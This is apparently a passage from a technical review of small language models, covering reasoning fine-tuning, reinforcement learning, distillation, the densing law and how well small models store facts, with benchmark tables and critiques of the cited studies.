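The weight is 1 for a problem the model solves half the time (p = 0.5). With λ = 1, it falls to about 0.69 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

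VibeThinker's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. That excludes Alibaba's pretraining of the base model, but it is still slightly more than the cost of the best Puro-2B run, which pretrained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch.

Xu and colleagues argue that leaked questions can't explain the scores, because the 2025 competitions took place after Alibaba released the base model. The timing rules out leaks during pretraining, but the post-training data could be newer. The team removed examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but this check misses reworded questions.

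The larger follow-up, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence. It tested a 3-billion-parameter model on programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, ending about two weeks before publication. The model passed 123 of 128 first submissions (four attempts at each of 32 problems), while GPT-5.2 passed 122. It also scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. On GPQA it scored 70.2%, compared with 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

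Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can fit into few parameters but broad knowledge cannot. This is consistent with the measurements of storage capacity, because a method for checking a proof or searching for a solution applies to many problems and may take up far less space than facts do.

VibeThinker-3B was trained on long solutions, contrary to the advice to give small models short ones. In the second stage of fine-tuning, the team kept only solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. The two findings could both be true if small models benefit from long reasoning only after training on a great deal of it. Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems for two passes and cut answers off at 16,000 tokens. VibeThinker-1.5B could use 40,000 tokens, started from a base model that specialized in mathematics, and was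 trained further with reinforcement learning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

### Reasoning and agent work in one model

Meta tried to train MobileLLM-R2 for both competition mathematics and agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on another 210 billion. Mathematics and code made up 43% of the data in the first half of mid-training and 88% in the second. Post-training, which included no reinforcement learning, used about 2.4 million examples of general instructions and reasoning, 8.8 million of long reasoning and agent work, and 812,000 answers that the model wrote itself.

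Zhao and colleagues tested the model against others with up to 7.3 billion parameters, including these:

| Test | MobileLLM-R2, 2.5B | Qwen3.5 2B | SmolLM3 3B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.4% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 58.5% | 54.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.3% | 12.6% | 28.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.9% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
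| MMLU | 56.5% | 65.9% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 63.4% |

MobileLLM-R2's result on SWE-bench Verified stands out: it repaired nearly a third of the software faults, about twice as many as the next best model. Its lead on AIME is less than one point, and the comparison omits VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 80.3% in its developers' own tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, MobileLLM-R2 leads with only 5.2%, so its skill at repairing code does not extend to all agent work. Its MMLU score is the lowest of the five models.

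Long reasoning and agent work call for different habits. The model's median answer to a 2025 AIME problem was about 13,000 tokens long, or roughly two minutes of writing on the M4 Max laptop. On SWE-bench, it wrote a median of 210 tokens before each action. To see whether one small model could learn both habits, the researchers trained three versions:

| Fine-tuning data | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
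|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | 90.8% | 38.3% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Agent work only | 30.0% | 2.6% | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| Both | 91.2% | 37.1% | 29.3% | 27.0% |

A 2.5-billion-parameter model that was skilled at competition problems scored 0.0% on repairing software. Adding examples of agent work to its training data raised that score to 27.0% and lowered its scores on the hardest reasoning tests by only one or two points. The model was evidently large enough to learn both skills once its training data covered them.

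The last stage of training was on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher, Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer, provides its probabilities for every token of that answer. This teaches the student how to continue after its own mistakes, which rarely appear in a teacher's solutions.

The results of distillation depended heavily on the earlier fine-tuning data. When that data marked messages and function calls in a different format from the teacher's, distillation cut the model's average AIME score from 43.4% to 17.1%. Matching the format made the drop smaller, and when the teacher rewrote a quarter of the fine-tuning solutions, distillation raised the score from 43.9% to 54.9%. Without the rewritten solutions, the model needed four rounds of distillation to get that far.

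For agent work, the best method was to have the student start a task and the teacher finish it. In a smaller experiment, this raised accuracy in multi-step BFCL conversations from 14.3% to 30.8%. Keeping only the teacher's endings that passed a correctness check lowered accuracy to 16.5%, because the check discarded many of the difficult situations that the student most needed to learn to recover from.

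The figure of 1.2 trillion tokens understates the compute used to train the model, because Muse-Glimmer also guided all of the pretraining and mid-training. If this teacher uses all 30 billion of its parameters for each token, running it took four times as much compute as training the student. Zhao and colleagues stress that Qwen3-1.7B was pretrained on about 30 times as many tokens, but the gap in total compute is much smaller.

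### When more pretraining stops helping

Meta's researchers argue that post-training can't make up for a weak base model. To test this, they fine-tuned five saved versions of MobileLLM-R2 in the same two stages, without the final distillation.

| Tokens seen | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 after | LiveCodeBench after | BFCL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 trillion | 22.4% | 85.4% | 29.6% | 21.9% | 39.7% |
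| 0.8 trillion | 28.4% | 84.8% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 41.1% |
| 1.2 trillion | 31.6% | 87.6% | 36.5% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
| 1.3 trillion (mid-training) | 37.2% | 90.2% | 45.0% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| 1.4 trillion (mid-training) | 45.0% | 90.2% | 49.8% | 38.6% | 48.1% |

The argument holds for hard tasks but not for easier ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the weakest version started 23 points behind the strongest and finished five behind. On the harder AIME, it finished 20 points behind. The 210 billion tokens of mid-training raised the AIME score about twice as much as the preceding 800 billion tokens of pretraining.

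A developer would like to know when to stop pretraining without post-training every saved version. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called sampling lift:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

The lift from pass@1 to pass@16 estimates how many problems a model can solve sometimes but not reliably. Suppose two base models each solve 40% of problems on the first try. If one only ever solves the same 40%, its pass@16 is also 40% and its lift is zero. If the other has a 40% chance on every problem, its pass@16 is nearly 100% and its lift is about 60 points. The second model has many more problems that post-training could teach it to solve reliably.

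During pretraining, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 leveled off or fell, so the lift shrank. Versions whose lift had stopped growing improved little with post-training. A lift of zero can mean either that a model solves every problem or that it solves none.

The researchers combined the lift with scores on 20 ordinary tests in a formula that predicts a model's BFCL score after post-training. They fitted the formula to versions saved before step 500,000 of a training run, and it tracked the scores of later versions fairly well. Coding tests had the most weight, at 37.7%. The developers would stop pretraining when the predicted score leveled off.

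The formula is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Meta saved a version every 50,000 steps, so one run provides only about nine versions to fit a formula with 21 inputs. The weight on each input is therefore uncertain, and the formula may not suit another model or task. Tool use also had not leveled off in the final run, since the BFCL score rose more over the last 400 billion pretraining tokens than over the previous 400 billion.

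### Text that connects two subjects

A small model trained on more mathematics may get worse at something else. To reduce this trade-off, Meta added "bridge" documents that combine subjects, such as a plain-language explanation of a program or a mathematics problem written as a factual passage. Meta used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 108 billion tokens of these documents from existing web pages and other sources. The bridge documents made up 15.8% of the pretraining text.

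After 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the full run, a model trained with bridge documents beat one trained without them on all 19 tests. Its average score was 39.0%, compared with 37.8% for the other model, and the gains ranged from 0.1 to 3.0 points. Many of the gains are small, but a model is unlikely to improve on all 19 tests by luck.

The cause of the 1.3-point gain is less certain. Maini and colleagues had already improved small models by training them on rewritten web text, without trying to connect subjects. The bridge-data test had no third model trained on an equal amount of ordinary rewritten text, which would have shown whether the connections themselves helped. It also compared only base models, so it is unknown how much of the gain remains after post-training.

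### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new. The models that learned to name molecules scored zero before fine-tuning, and a reasoning model that could not repair any software learned to do so from examples. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from rewards for its own answers, can also teach something new.

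Skeptics think rewards make a model more likely to repeat solutions it could already find. Imagine a base model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 25.5% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer problems.

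*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and image reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results.

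The same study found that distillation from a stronger teacher does extend what a model can solve. VibeThinker's developers used distillation before reinforcement learning and published no scores from between the two, so the contribution of each is unknown and the model is weak evidence for either side.

That study's experiments used models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The most relevant evidence for a small model comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026). They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way.

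After training on only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They conclude that the narrowing reported by skeptics comes from the preceding fine-tuning.

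That conclusion goes too far. Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found the narrowing. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, but the base models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. The one-billion-parameter experiment does show that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve many problems within 32 attempts that it could not solve in that many before.

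*KARL* (2026), a study of models that search for information, has a similar limitation. It trained the large model GLM 4.5 Air with reinforcement learning, and the trained model got better results in two attempts than the base model did in 16. That is a big improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to show everything the base model could do.

### A first success is necessary

An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reconciles much of this. The task was to transform a five-digit string in two to four steps. Each step either moved the first digit to the end or added three to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives pass@1 before and after.

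| Fine-tuning | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, but never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Three models had learned two operations and could perform each almost perfectly, but two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a full solution that could earn a reward. A hundred examples combining the operations were enough for those two models to begin learning from it.

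Gemma seemed to be an exception, since it went from 0% to 48%. But Qu found that before training, it had solved six of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the training a few successes to reinforce. On new problems, Gemma's pass@64 rose from zero to 50%, so the training did more than increase the likelihood of solutions that a user could have found by sampling the old model 64 times.

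Other studies also find that reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters failed to learn a behavior that they had almost no probability of producing beforehand. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many rewarded attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found gains in pass@128 only when the problems were difficult for the model but not beyond its ability.

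Both sides are therefore partly right. Reinforcement learning depends on solutions that the base model can already produce, even if only rarely, and it can build on them until the model solves problems it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new ability is mostly a matter of definition, but a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of no use to someone who gets only one answer.

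A developer can also use a teacher to help a model achieve its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in several model families. Because the method includes a teacher, the results don't show what rewards can do alone.

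### The smallest base model worth post-training

The least compute-intensive way to check whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning is to sample many answers to the training problems first. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If every attempt at every problem fails, the model isn't ready. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward.

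Their earliest successful model took only about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to pretrain, less than a nanochat run that matches GPT-2. It started with a score of about 2% on GSM8K, almost the same as L20-Edu-135M, which learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The successful model had seven times as many parameters and more mathematics in its training text. Some runs that started from its early versions also failed, and the reported scores exclude them. A starting score of 2% on a test like GSM8K is therefore borderline, and chance can decide whether reinforcement learning works.

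Adding suitable pretraining text helps a small model gain more from reinforcement learning, and it takes less compute than adding parameters. Bansal and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, which took 20% more pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning then raised its MATH score by much more than before. A four-billion-parameter model took four times the compute and started from a higher score, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original one-billion-parameter model did.

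The choice of post-training also depends on what else the model has to do. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions lowered the one-billion-parameter model's scores on six other tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. That loss doesn't matter in a model that only names molecules, but it does in a small general assistant, whose scores on knowledge tests are already low.

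## What comparisons across released models show

Researchers compare released models to see how the size needed for a given score has changed over the years, which experiments on a single training recipe can't show. There are hundreds of released models from many developers.

### Current small models

The table lists some of the smallest current models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Many of these models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first.

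| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Test | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | – | MMLU-Pro | 29.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B (2025) | 1.7 billion | about 36 trillion | MMLU-Pro | 40.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | – | MMLU-Pro | 55.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | – | MMLU-Pro | – | 79.1% |
| MobileLLM-R2 | 2.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | AIME 2024 | – | 59.4% |
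| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | GSM8K | 88.6% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | – | GSM8K | 89.2% | – |

The Qwen scores come from the model cards of Alibaba's Qwen team, and the MobileLLM-R2 score comes from Meta. The last three rows come from KDnuggets' *Best Small Language Models on Hugging Face Right Now!* and call for some caution, because the article also lists a score of 91.1% for Phi-4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. That is almost certainly a mistake for a model of this size.

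The Qwen rows can be compared with each other, as can the two GSM8K rows, but no other rows are comparable. The newer 2-billion-parameter Qwen model has 18% more parameters than Qwen3 1.7B and scores 15 points higher on MMLU-Pro when answering directly. But it scores lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with 61.2% compared with 68.2% for the older model.

Written reasoning raises the smallest model's score above what Qwen3 1.7B, a model twice its size, gets when it answers directly. But the reasoning uses more compute for every answer, which a parameter count doesn't reflect.

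Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also ran the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without reasoning. According to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes the results, the model scored 65.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of conversational agents, but 23.6% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing. Whether 0.8 billion parameters are enough therefore depends on the task.

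### How the densing law measures progress

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put the progress of released models into one number. They call it capability density, and it compares a model's size with the size that a standard recipe would need for the same score. The calculation has four steps:

1. The researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters, all on the same kind of text, using 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula, L = a/N^α + b/D^β, that predicts loss from size and tokens. L here is the loss on the answers to test questions, including worked reasoning that GPT-4o wrote, and not the loss on ordinary text.
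2. Most reference models only guessed on the tests, so they couldn't show how loss relates to scores. The researchers used larger, well-trained models for this and fitted an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance, rises steeply, and flattens again near the best possible score.
3. To rate a released model, they worked backward from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the number of parameters a reference model would need if it had trained on one trillion tokens. This is the released model's effective size, N̂.
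4. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size: ρ = N̂/N.

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's own parameter count. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models from their scores on MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, another programming test and a set of reasoning problems. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3.

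The law describes the highest density at each date, which grew exponentially:

ln ρ_max = A × t + B

The highest density grew by about 0.7% a day, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

### A year at that rate, and four years

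Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 11-fold in a year. At that rate, a test score that requires 14 billion parameters today would require 1.3 billion a year from now.

Extending the trend further soon gives absurd results. The same score would take 120 million parameters after two years, 11 million after three and one million after four. In Eldan and Li's experiments, a one-million-parameter model could barely continue a children's story. Qwen3.5's vocabulary has 248,320 entries, so a model that small using it could give each entry only four parameters and would have almost none left for the rest of the network.

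The measure also breaks down as models improve. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a tiny gain in score corresponds to a very large gain in effective size, and scores above the curve have no corresponding effective size. Xiao and colleagues accept that researchers will have to keep replacing the tests. Density also hasn't grown at a constant rate. On MMLU alone, it doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT came out and every 95 days afterward.

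Density also doesn't measure training efficiency, because overtraining raises it. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, while a released model may be trained on any number. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and better training sets. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much density could rise from more training text alone. It predicts the same loss for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. The smaller model therefore has a density of 1.6, which is less than one doubling for 11 times as much text. Density rose at least 30-fold, or nearly five doublings, from the first Llama to the best models of 2024, so most of the rise must have come from something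 else, such as better text, better training methods, or text that resembles the tests.

Pruning saves a developer compute, but it doesn't always produce the best models for their size. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B both had lower density than the larger model that Meta pruned to make them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the pruned models needed more training.

### Obscure facts

If density doubles every 3.5 months, a new small model should know as much as an older model several times its size. Li tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions that a model can answer only if it has stored the fact. Some ask for facts such as the year a particular bridge opened, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

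Li sorted the questions into seven levels using six models of increasing size, starting with Qwen2.5 0.5B. Level one holds the questions that this model got right. Levels two through six each hold the questions that the next larger model was the first to get right, and level seven holds those that all six got wrong. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven levels, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

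Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Every tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score, and every doubling added 4.8. Li's published estimates imply a score of about 26% for a typical model with 1.3 billion parameters, 31% for one with 2.6 billion and 42% for one with 13 billion. Models below one billion parameters got almost nothing right at the third level.

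Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Part of that close fit comes from how Li built the test. The levels depend on which size of model knew the answer, and Li discarded about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model had succeeded where a larger one failed. SimpleQA, which other researchers built without this sorting, gives nearly as close a fit (R² = 0.90), though for only ten models. The line is less accurate for individual small models. It puts several small Qwen models at 30% to 40% of their real size, because they know less than other models of the same size.

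### No improvement with time

To look for progress over time, Li added the release date to the formula and fitted it to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The new term measures how much the score rises with each month of release date among models of the same size.

The densing law makes a definite prediction for this term. In this fit, a tenfold increase in size was worth 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. If effective size doubles every 3.5 months, the monthly gain should be

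0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.0129,

or about 15 percentage points a year. Li measured 0.0013, or 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The result is far below the prediction and could be zero.

The data rule out the densing law's pace but not slow progress. At the upper end of that interval, the effective size for facts would double about every 14 months, which would still matter to someone planning a small model.

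Li wrote the paper and its code in about four days with help from AI agents, so an independent check was valuable. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version and found two serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the method described in the paper, and this rounding favored small models that guess a lot. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the method is not a reliable way to determine the size of a model when its developer hasn't disclosed it.

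The trend remained flat when Sturgeon and Chan refitted it with allowances for developer and model family, without the models that defined the levels, and with both scoring methods. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero, compared with a predicted 0.0117 for that version.

More frequent refusals could hide gains in newer models' knowledge, but they probably aren't the main reason for the lack of improvement. The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, so a model scored higher by refusing than by guessing wrongly, and its results also showed no improvement.

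### Do skills compress while facts do not?

Both findings can be true if one concerns reasoning and the other concerns knowledge. VibeThinker's developers concluded that reasoning fits into few parameters but broad knowledge does not. The year a bridge opened, for example, can't be inferred from anything else a model has learned, so storing it takes some of the model's limited capacity however good the training recipe is.

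This explanation predicts that scores at a fixed size should rise fastest on tests of reasoning and hardly at all on tests of recall. Li checked it against scores that developers had published for open models:

| Test | Models | R² with size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
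| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |

As the explanation predicts, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year with no increase in model size, while scores on SimpleQA barely changed.

A second comparison uses two models of the same size from one developer, Qwen3 4B and its successor, Qwen3.5 4B. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the older model answered 12.7% of the questions correctly and the newer one 12.8% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Qwen reports a larger gain on MMLU-Pro, from 74.0% to 79.1% after reasoning. More than doubling the size, to 9 billion parameters, raised recall to 14.7%. When the newer 4-billion-parameter model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 80% of the time instead of declining to answer.

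Contamination and test-like training text could also produce the same pattern, because questions from MMLU and GPQA are public. Scores would then rise each year on the famous tests and stay flat on obscure questions, even if skills did not compress into smaller models at all. Only new questions can separate the two explanations. VibeThinker-3B's results on programming contests held shortly before its release and phi-1.5's results on GSM1k's newly written problems suggest that much of the gain in skill is real.

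There is also less evidence about very small models than about larger ones. Developers seldom publish GPQA or SimpleQA scores for models with a few hundred million parameters, and most of those scores would be close to what guessing would produce.

A small model's knowledge can become more useful even if its capacity for facts is fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li found that cleaner training text leaves more of that capacity for useful facts. MMLU tests textbook knowledge, so a training recipe that uses the limited capacity for textbook material can raise a model's score even as the model recalls fewer facts about bridges. Li's data are consistent with this account, since recall depended heavily on how much people write about a subject. Among subjects with page-view figures, views of the English Wikipedia article predicted recall better than the number of languages with an article did.

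### Progress at small training budgets

The densing law is about parameter counts. A developer with little money also wants to know how far better methods have reduced training compute, and the findings on that are less encouraging for small projects.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for that gain in small models. They trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

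Individually, most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the modern changes and the transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

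The missing gains depend on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a leading model in 2023, it accounts for most of a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones.

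*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence for this bias by treating it as conclusively proven. It relies on 2025 work, and the measurements by Gundlach and colleagues stop at 29 million parameters. The rest of their curve is extrapolated, and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's fitted exponent. Better settings for the LSTM could also have narrowed the gap.

A small model can also have a large training budget. Training SmolLM2-1.7B took more compute than the 2023 budget at which those large gains appear. Because the study increased model size and data together, it is unknown whether a heavily overtrained small model gains as much as a large one.

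*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. It combined seven public model recipes with seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold. Replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. By Patel and Han's figures, both changes together cut it about 15-fold over six years. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, but fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold (12 × 3.7).

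Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain the most from careful data selection because their capacity is so limited. This is plausible and agrees with the ablations, but Patel and Han did not train larger models to test it.

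A 15-fold gain over six years is 1.57-fold a year, whereas the densing law implies that the parameters needed for a given score fall 11-fold a year. The two studies cover different periods and tests, and the densing law follows only the best model at each date, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from heavy overtraining, synthetic text and larger teacher models, which Patel and Han kept out of their experiment. All three allow the finished model to be smaller by using more compute elsewhere. The memory a useful model needs has therefore fallen much faster than the compute needed to train one from scratch.

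### Hidden data, leaked questions and missing failures

Many developers do not disclose what text they trained their models on, or even how much. Li's formula includes size and date but not training tokens. Because developers have often trained larger models on more text, some of the formula's size effect may be due to data.

Leaked test questions distort density estimates more than they distort scores. If doubling a reference model's size raises its score by five points, a leak that adds five points to another model's score doubles that model's estimated density, even though the model has not improved. Xiao and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because fine-tuning data may resemble the tests. But they note that many developers now mix such data into pretraining, and they took scores from the developers' own reports where they could. Their 29 models include the phi series, whose scores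 dropped on the new questions in GSM1k.

The choice of tests can change even the direction of a trend. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, plotted the scores of 12 models on a security test in which they judge code, network traffic and system logs. Scores rose with size, peaked among the middle-sized models and then fell. Tan and colleagues propose that a larger model is better at guessing what a damaged input was meant to be, and so corrects the irregularities that reveal an attack. Consistent with this, in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same text, the internal representations of normal and malicious inputs moved closer together as size increased. The peak itself is weaker evidence, because the 12 models differ in much more than size, and Tan and colleagues chose the formula that predicts a peak without deriving it.

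Developers have little reason to release poor models, so most failures are missing from the record, and published models make each size look more capable than a typical attempt would be. The densing law adds to this bias by tracking only the best model at each date. As more developers release models, the best score will tend to rise by luck alone, even if the average doesn't improve. Li's set of 93 models also excludes some failures, namely models that refused too many questions or that post-training had damaged.
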